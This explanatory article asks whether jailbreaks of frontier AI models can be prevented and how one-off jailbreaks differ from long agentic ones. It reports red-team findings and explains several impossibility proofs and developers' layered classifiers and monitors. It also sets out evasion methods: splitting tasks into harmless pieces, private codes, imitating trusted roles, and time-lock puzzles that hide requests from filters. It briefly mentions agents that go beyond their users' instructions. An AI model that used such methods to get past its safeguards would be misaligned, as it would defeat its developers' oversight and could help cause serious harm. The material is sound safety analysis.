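# Can jailbreaks of frontier AI models be prevented, and how do one-off jailbreaks differ from long agentic ones?

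## What counts as a jailbreak, and what would preventing one mean?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, with which a user gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, because those models would be the most useful to someone planning serious harm. The main worries are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Many people think determined attackers, including states, will eventually jailbreak every new frontier model. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak and what counts as preventing one.

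A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else. The developer then gives it refusal training, which uses examples where the right reply to a dangerous request is to decline. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude models are trained to refuse questions about producing biological weapons, for example, but remain vulnerable. The model has learned only roughly, from examples, which requests to refuse, so it can misjudge an unusual one.

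For a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a publisher sets up a model to chat about a detective novel and trains it never to name the murderer. The model politely refuses when a reader asks for the name, but it may reveal the name when asked to write the murderer's signed letter of apology.

Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to stop misuse, and refusal training is one of them. Others include classifiers (separate automated systems that judge whether a request or an output is harmful and can block it), monitoring, account bans and rules about who gets access. Defence in depth means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. Developers and outside testers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission.

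When a model has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. The company added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest held only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but much of the dispute was over the definition of a jailbreak. Pliny counted getting past a refusal, whereas Anthropic required an attack to defeat its core safeguards and give the attacker real uplift, meaning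 help beyond what other available tools already allow.

### How many requests, and for how long

A narrow jailbreak, such as the apology letter, unblocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. An example would be a wording that made the publisher's model reveal anything it had learned to withhold.

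Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, it is one that can succeed across many prohibited requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 sets a higher bar for cybersecurity, where the technique must unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. The research organisation FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it draws detailed, on-topic responses to at least 75% of the questions in one domain of harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. A technique that drew detailed, on-topic answers to 80% of a list of questions about hacking would pass FAR.AI's test but might still fail Anthropic's, which concerns carrying out tasks rather than answering questions.

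Jailbreaks also differ in how long they have to hold. A one-off jailbreak yields one or a few forbidden answers, and the attacker must start again for the next request. An agentic jailbreak, also called long-horizon, keeps a model working on a forbidden task through many steps. The model acts as an agent, meaning it pursues a goal with tools such as a command line or a browser. It runs a command, reads the result, changes its plan and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times, and the safeguards get a new chance to catch it at each step. But a long task also gives the attacker options, such as decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless.

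Casual usage conflates how universal a jailbreak is with how long the interaction lasts. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the red-teaming that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does for the British government, contrasts universal jailbreaks with the "one off" case in which a model says something toxic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, separates "universality" from "depth", which ranges from a single exchange to long agentic work. This separation is useful because both universal and non-universal jailbreaks occur at either depth.

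In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic, the model's developer, described the jailbreak as narrow and one-off. The researchers had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. While the restriction was still in force, CNAS described the severity of the finding as contested.

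"Do Anything Now", a prompt that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch, was a universal, one-off jailbreak. CNAS recounts that a user could add the same text to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get an answer. A jailbreak that works on many questions won't necessarily work throughout a long task. When UK AISI tested Fable 5, its red-teamers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that after about two more days of work, the attack sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for a complete long task.

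Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, found a long-lasting jailbreak but not a broad one. It found a single strategy for making Claude Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Adapting that strategy to the launch version of the safeguards took five days. The firm also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those did not carry over to other tasks.

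UK AISI found universal, agentic jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026. They worked across the cyber domain, and some kept working through long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. They showed little sign of a jailbreak tax, the loss in performance that a jailbreak can cause. The testers often developed one within hours, though OpenAI had given them information that no real attacker would have, including the reasoning of the automated monitor that judged their requests. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the testers reported, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

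"The model was jailbroken" describes all these cases, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether the attacker got a paragraph of text or sustained help breaking into computers. The subject also matters, because the same model can be much harder to jailbreak for some kinds of harm than for others. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

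### Two things that are not jailbreaks

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants instructions in text the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. If the publisher's model searched the web for reviews, and one page contained a hidden instruction to name the murderer and the model followed it, the model would spoil the ending for an innocent reader.

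OpenAI tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.0 against known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.91 against attacks through search and function-calling. These scores don't indicate how well it resists jailbreaks, because a model can resist injection by ignoring instructions from a source with no authority, while a jailbreaker is someone whose instructions it would normally follow. The terms do overlap in one case, since OpenAI also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, such as those in the system message that frames a conversation.

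An attacker also doesn't need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set in training) anyone can download. Anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it with no classifier, monitoring or account to ban. Davies saw much less progress in protecting models against attackers with that kind of access, and according to the summary of the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The argument about whether developers can prevent jailbreaks is therefore mostly about closed models, which users can reach only through a company's own service or a partner's.

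### Four meanings of "prevented"

In the strictest sense, preventing jailbreaks means that the model never gives a forbidden output to anyone. No current model meets this standard, even before anyone attacks it. Fable 5 was tested without a system prompt on a standard set of harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, which were single requests rather than sustained attacks. Anthropic, which ran the test, judged that 96.94% of the replies did not facilitate the harm, so about 3% did.

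This standard also depends on what the developer chooses to forbid. Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, finding a flaw is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, and it regards the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as falling within that margin. Blocking more harmless requests therefore creates more ways for a model to count as jailbroken. By contrast, Anthropic does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because it publishes those instructions itself.

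A second standard allows stray answers and requires only that no universal jailbreak exist. Testing can show that a model fails this standard but not that it passes, because a universal jailbreak may exist that testers haven't found. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model.

Preventing jailbreaks can also mean making them too expensive for a given attacker. FAR.AI measured safeguards this way in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ran the same attacks on four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 in usage fees per jailbreak found. The tests left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts, so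 Gleave presents them in The Cognitive Revolution as a minimum standard. A cost of around $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not an intelligence service, so anyone who claims prevention in this sense needs to specify the attacker. Anthropic did so when it wrote that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

The loosest meaning of prevention is that no jailbreak leads to serious harm. OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes several successful steps, so safeguards can fail at one step and still stop the attacker at another. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that also focuses on potential harm. It scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If the technique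 adds nothing beyond existing tools, the scale doesn't score the other three factors.

One worked example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale has no separate score for how long a jailbreak lasts. Anthropic reasons that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful task. That is plausible as a rule, but the Firefox jailbreak worked for a demanding task despite having very little breadth.

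Judging jailbreaks by harm makes sense if harm is the concern, but it gives the developer more room for interpretation than counting forbidden outputs. Anthropic's public claims have moved toward this standard. The company stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and later reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

People who seem to disagree about prevention are often using different standards. Davies said in December 2025 that the field was a long way from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries. Seven months later, by Anthropic's account, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both can be right, since a safeguard may take a great deal of effort to defeat and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

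### The claim that every model will fall

Anthropic has conceded much of the claim that determined attackers will eventually succeed against any new model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, dated 12 June 2026, the company wrote that it suspected perfect jailbreak resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider". It said that every safeguard used in the industry was vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone would likely find universal ones eventually.

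The company had a motive for saying so that day, because a jailbreak is a poor reason to withdraw one model if every model has them. But OpenAI admitted much the same about universal jailbreaks a month later. Davies, who works for neither company, had already reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

Anthropic defended a narrower goal than either absolute standard. It aimed to make jailbreaks either limited in scope or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. Success therefore depends on how much jailbreaks cost and how much harm they do. Hardly anyone still disputes the weak claim that somebody will get some forbidden output from each new model. The contested claim is that attackers will find jailbreaks they can afford that are broad and durable enough to do serious damage before the developer notices.

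## Is there a proof that no model can be made jailbreak-proof?

No, and the claim is false if taken literally, because nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses every request. Such a model would be useless, though, and researchers have proved narrower theorems about models that stay useful. Each theorem rests on assumptions that a real frontier model may or may not meet. Other reasons for pessimism come from experiments.

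### Trying again and again

The simplest argument assumes that each jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability e, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The probability that N attempts all fail is then (1 − e)^N, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

If a safeguard fails once in ten thousand tries (e = 0.0001), an attacker who tries 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and about 46,000 tries raise the chance to 99%. A script can easily send that many requests. To limit an attacker with a million tries to a 1% chance of success, the developer would have to reduce e to about one in a hundred million.

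The formula holds only if the attempts are unlimited, independent and unpunished, and if e stays fixed. Independence is doubtful, because a classifier that blocks a request for its subject will probably block the next rewording too. The thousandth try may therefore add much less to the chance of success than the first.

The chance of success also varies from one request to another. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested small open-weight models on hundreds of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 variations of each, and found that no single e described the whole set. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed one time in a hundred and the other half one time in a million. The average is about 0.005, and the formula with that average predicts success on more than 99% of requests after 1,000 tries each. But the attacker would succeed on nearly all the easy requests and almost none of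 the hard ones, or about 50% overall.

Suppose the developer punishes jailbreak attempts by closing the account with a 1% chance after each failure. With e = 0.0001, the attacker has only about a 1% chance of succeeding with each account before it is closed, and so needs around 460 accounts for a 99% chance overall. The total number of attempts is still about 46,000, but the attacker also has to pay for the accounts.

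If the developer learns from the attacker's failures and makes repairs that halve e after every 10,000 failed attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success levels off at about 86%, however long the attack goes on. Faster repairs would keep it lower.

All of this assumes that e is above zero. For a model with no outside classifier, there is a theoretical argument that it is.

### The prompt as evidence

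*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋). Before any prompt, the bad component has a small weight α and the good one has the rest, so the model's overall distribution is P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. This assumption has some basis, because a model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and to predict the next word it has to infer from the words so far which kind of writer it is continuing.

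Suppose the publisher's model from the previous section is a mixture of a discreet critic and a gossip who gives away endings. Training has made the gossip very rare. But if a user's prompt reads like something the gossip would write and the critic would not, the prompt is evidence that the gossip is writing, so the model continues as the gossip would. By Bayes' rule, the odds of gossip to critic after the prompt equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the gossip is than the critic to write that prompt.

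Wolf and colleagues use β for the strength of the evidence in an average sentence written by the bad component. Each such sentence multiplies the bad component's odds by at least exp(β), on average. Suppose the bad component's starting weight, α, is one in a million and β is 2, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The bad component's weight is then about 0.04% after three sentences, 2% after five, 55% after seven, and more than 98% after nine.

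Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and let γ be a negative ceiling that the bad component's average score never exceeds. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4), with natural logarithms.

For the example above, with ε = 0.1, that comes to nine sentences. If better training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the figure would rise only to thirteen. This part of the theorem is discouraging because enormous improvements in average behaviour add only a few sentences of protection.

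The researchers tested the idea on models from Meta's open-weight Llama family. They estimated β at between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. On one trait, agreeableness, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model tipped after roughly three sentences, as their estimates had predicted.

Some common defences lengthen the prompt a jailbreak needs but don't rule one out. If the developer puts standing instructions before the conversation, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh those too. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only a log n term to the required length.

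Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before its safety training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

How far the theorem applies to a frontier model depends mainly on what it assumes about the bad component. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two components, so assuming a mixture is a weak assumption by itself. But the theorem also requires one component to stay bad whatever the prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good one however long the text runs. A model might have a tiny chance of writing any given forbidden sentence without containing such a component.

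The construction is also hard for an attacker to use. It builds the prompt from sentences drawn from the bad component, which nobody can access directly. The researchers instead drew them from a copy of the model that they had retrained to behave badly. Retraining a copy is easy with an open-weight model and much harder with a closed one.

The experiments tested character traits, namely agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Getting a model to sound disagreeable is different from getting it to give correct instructions for something difficult. The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters, shaped by training and standing instructions, but not a separate classifier that reads the conversation and cuts it off. The next question is whether such a classifier could catch whatever the model lets through.

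### Filters that judge by meaning

A filter that looks for particular words is easy to build and easy to avoid. Developers want a filter that judges by meaning, so that it blocks every harmful answer and no others. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why no such filter can be perfect.

The first applies when a model writes computer programs. A program might run a long calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, print the murderer's name. It spoils the novel only if that happens. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every calculation, whether it will finish. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues apply, extends this to any non-trivial property of what programs do. Acting as malware is such a property, so whether a program has it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program.

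The paper acknowledges that its theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real computers are finite, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them, though checking what a program will do is also hard in practice. A filter can get around undecidability by rejecting every program it cannot verify as harmless. It will never pass a harmful program, but it will also reject a great many harmless ones, so a coding assistant with such a filter wouldn't be very useful.

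Their other argument holds for outputs of limited length. Suppose a reader and the publisher's model use a private code in which "the gardens were lovely" stands for the name of the murderer. That sentence is then as much of a spoiler as the name, but a filter that has only the output and not the code can't detect it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, because some code could turn any sentence into any other, a filter that treats sentences with the same meaning alike must allow either every output or none.

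The proof depends on the model being able to apply any code a user describes. Models in 2023 often made mistakes at this, but the paper predicted that tools such as code interpreters would close the gap. The proof depends even more on the filter seeing only the output. A filter that also reads the user's request would see the code being set up, and the paper acknowledges that its strict result doesn't cover that case. It argues that attackers could still get around such a filter, partly by decomposition, which a later section covers. It recommends treating jailbreaks as a computer security problem and relying on access controls and user monitoring, as security engineers do with other problems they can't fully solve.

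### Filters weaker than the model

Reading a request doesn't help a filter that can't interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, 2025) proves a theorem based on this limitation. A developer normally wants a filter that uses much less compute than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer might as well use it in the model's place, and would then have to ask how to keep the filter itself safe.

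The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. The standard version starts with a number and squares it again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, if n is 33 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and that exponent can be replaced with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2 to the power 4 is 16, the same answer. The shortcut is still fast with a large n and a billion squarings, but cryptographers believe that anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another.

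In the proof, the attacker locks a forbidden request with the answer to such a puzzle. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the locked request in an ordinary-looking prompt by encoding them in small, arbitrary choices of wording. The model decodes them, solves the puzzle, unlocks the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. It can't even detect the puzzle, because no test that runs that quickly can reliably distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

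Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that simply blocks everything. Under that condition, and provided time-lock puzzles exist, no filter significantly faster than the model can separate the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Running a slower check only on suspicious requests wouldn't help, since the attacker's prompts don't look suspicious.

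The paper also proves a similar theorem for filters on outputs, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. However, that proof constructs its own definition of harm, with the harm locked inside a puzzle. This definition is meant to represent answers whose consequences show only when somebody acts on them.

The theorem establishes that some models exist which no fast filter can protect, but its weak point is the model used in the proof, which searches for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever instructions it finds inside. No developer would knowingly build such a model, and the paper acknowledges that the model's behaviour is contrived. It also argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That is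 a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT has the same weakness.

In a milder and more plausible version of the gap, a small classifier sometimes misreads a request that a larger model understands, with no cryptography involved. Testing is needed to find out how often that happens. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activity while it works, and the paper presents its result as a reason to put the judgment inside the model. Glukhov and colleagues also set such methods aside.

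According to a more recent theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), no defence wrapped around a model can eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning roughly that it treats similar inputs similarly. The usefulness condition again excludes a model that refuses everything. Continuity is a strong condition, and a classifier that stops a conversation outright does not meet it, because it jumps from "allow" to "block" at some point.

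### The precedent of image recognition

The best-known reason for pessimism is that researchers have failed to solve a simpler problem. More than a decade ago, they discovered that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake a cat for a truck. They called such pictures adversarial examples. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that some 9,000 papers on the subject had produced no satisfactory long-term defence.

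The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist such attacks. The most robust one on this test classifies 75.28% of the pictures correctly under attack. Its robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 93.6% against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. So the attacker still succeeds about a quarter of the time, even on a toy problem with ten possible answers and a strict limit on the attack.

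The problem remains unsolved, but robustness has improved. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) includes an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% under attack. Raising accuracy under attack from 0% to three quarters is a large gain.

The same paper suggests why the rest is so hard. A CIFAR-10 picture is 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 dimensions. But when Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat", they varied in about 3,060, and most looked like noise to a person. A region that spans nearly all the dimensions is close to every point in the space, so a small change to any photograph of a truck is enough to make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks,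 the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the best network's regions were far larger than the set of pictures a person would call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues warn that making a model behave well on all possible text may be even harder.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich agree in *Position* (2025), for three reasons. First, "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas it is a matter of fact whether a network has mislabelled a cat. Second, a jailbreaker may type anything, while someone attacking an image classifier may change pixels only slightly. Third, a defender can use calculus to search for the worst image attack and then train against it, but that kind of search works badly with text. Human experts still find better text attacks than the software does, so a defender can't easily know the worst case.

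Language models are also easier to defend than image classifiers in some ways. A language model can decline to answer, which an image classifier can't. Attackers on image classifiers usually have the network's parameters and unlimited attempts, whereas users of a closed model don't have the parameters and may lose their accounts. Rando and colleagues discuss another objection, that preventing jailbreaks might be easier because some outputs are wrong in every context, whereas "cat" is sometimes the right answer for an image classifier. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take too many forms for a developer to list. They grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but saw hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what matters when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

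### Who is speaking?

The image precedent applies to language models only by analogy, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found a specific weakness in language models.

A model receives everything as a single stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages its tools have fetched and its own earlier reasoning. Hidden markers label each stretch of text with its source, and developers train the model to give some sources more authority than others. This works only if the model keeps track of the labels.

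To test this, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained them on identical passages under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran the probes on real conversations with the labels removed or swapped. The probes still classified the text by its style. When a user's messages were labelled as the output of a tool, the probes rated them 76–88% likely to be a user's on all four models. The models seem to represent text that sounds like a user's in nearly the same way as text labelled as a user's.

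Attackers can exploit this because anyone can imitate a style. The researchers tested six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of harmful requests in standard tests. Text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded about 60% of the time overall, and between 17% and 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models. When the researchers reworded the same text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

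The probes could also predict whether an attack would succeed before the model had written a word. Among 626 jailbreak attempts, those that confused the model least succeeded 9% of the time, and those that confused it most succeeded 90% of the time. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the least confusing to 70% for the most confusing. This is good evidence that the confusion causes the failures, since the researchers varied the confusion while holding the request constant.

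They conclude that current models resist known attacks mostly by recognising them. In a summary quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), they expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. They describe a flaw in how developers currently build and train models, not a limit on what anyone could build, and they list robust boundaries between roles as an open question. Their probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Fixing the flaw wouldn't end jailbreaks either, because a user can lie about why they want something without imitating anyone.

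### From existence to cost

If every frontier model met the theorems' conditions, a working jailbreak would exist for each of them, but finding it might still be infeasible. Similarly, every message encrypted with a standard 128-bit cipher has a key that opens it, and the repeated-tries formula guarantees that guessing will find that key eventually. This is not a practical concern, because guessing would take more than 10^38 tries.

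There is more reason for confidence in encryption, however, because cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts against precisely defined problems and failed to find them. Jailbreakers learn from each refusal rather than guessing blindly, and no theorem sets a minimum on the effort they need to find a working attack. No one can therefore prove that breaking a model must take a lot of effort, or that it must take only a little. Only testing gives an idea of the effort required, and a later section covers what testers have measured.

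The proofs also cover little of what happens after an attempt. Wolf and colleagues analyse how a model responds to a prompt, and Ball and colleagues analyse what a filter can detect in one. Neither theory accounts for a developer who notices a pattern over several weeks, closes the account, asks for identification or fixes the vulnerability. These measures can also fail, but the theorems don't show that they must.

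The proved results are conditional. If a model contains a persistently bad component of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe, then training that makes the component rare won't protect the model against every prompt. No algorithm can sort all programs by what they do. If time-lock puzzles exist, then some possible models can't be protected by a much faster outside filter unless it also turns away innocent users. The claim that attackers will jailbreak every new frontier model is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, given the history of image recognition and that Davies's team at UK AISI had jailbroken every model it tried.

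The theorems offer much less support for the claim that attackers will find jailbreaks broad and durable enough to do serious damage. The guarantee from Wolf and colleagues applies to the next sentence the model writes, but an agentic jailbreak has to keep working for hundreds of steps.

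## How do developers' safeguards block jailbreaks?

Developers check each request several times, using different kinds of systems, and they keep checking after the user has received an answer. OpenAI has published enough about GPT-5.6 for an outsider to follow a request through its system.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user wants GPT-5.6 Sol to find several flaws in a widely used program and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary users do this, so the user disguises the request.

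The model's refusal training may stop the request anyway, but it works much better on typical bad requests than on ones designed to defeat it. In OpenAI's usual test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a more capable model released that September, includes a harder test, which uses prompts that other AI models wrote to jailbreak GPT models. With every other safeguard off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts and 59.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, while Astra refused 98.2% and 91.5% respectively. Astra had an advantage because the prompts were written to jailbreak its predecessors. But half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so memorising attacks can't fully explain Astra's results.

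If the model doesn't refuse, a fast topic classifier scans the conversation to determine only whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A question about lasagne gets no further checks, while the user's request goes on to a slower monitor that uses more computing. The topic classifier can safely be oversensitive, because a false alarm only uses some extra computing.

The slower monitor is a language model that OpenAI has trained to reason about the company's safety policy. It identifies which threat on OpenAI's list, if any, a response falls under, and blocks the response if the risk is high. It also enforces some restrictions beyond the monitored model's own refusals, such as limits on searching for vulnerabilities at scale.

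GPT-5.6 Sol also has activation classifiers, which read the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes to produce each word. If they resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, and the answer then either resumes or ends there. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. It uses them for higher-risk cases and left them out of Luna, the cheapest model in the family.

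OpenAI kept this arrangement for Astra and added a monitor for a different problem, an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, because the agent keeps working while the monitor checks it.

### After the answer

Attackers can hide misuse from any check on a single exchange by splitting a task into pieces, especially if they spread the pieces over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI's automated systems therefore also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it. Businesses that serve many people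 through OpenAI's programming interface can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which rules out most dual-use cyber work and applies to accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitors also take in more context for these accounts. An attacker who is flagged enough times may therefore find the next attempt harder, whereas the simple repeated-tries formula assumes the same chance of success on every try.

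Developers can review old conversations only if they keep them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page about its Fable and Mythos models, the company keeps data from these models for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Automated systems assess the stored data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that this policy overrode earlier agreements with business customers under which Anthropic stored nothing, although Anthropic doesn't train on the data and logs any human access to it.

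Some customers have privacy obligations that make this difficult. Anthropic is introducing a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with no data retention for a limited period. The real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic can't search their past conversations for patterns.

### Constitutional Classifiers

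Anthropic published its method for building classifiers in January 2025. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. One version, for chemical weapons, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers that fit each part of the list. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and rewording these and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, then trains the classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

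The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updated its score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so it could cut off an answer mid-sentence.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would have given. Investigators traced one apparent success to a software bug. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system kept sending up to 128 more tokens.

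The prototype was far too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude's website. Anthropic built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

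Human attackers eventually got through. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that in a challenge with 339 participants, four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Further testing showed that attackers could split a harmful meaning between the question and the answer so that neither looked harmful alone. Private codes, such as "the gardens were lovely" for the murderer's name, split the meaning in the same way. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, built around an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. Compared with the old pair of classifiers, red-teamers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more compute.

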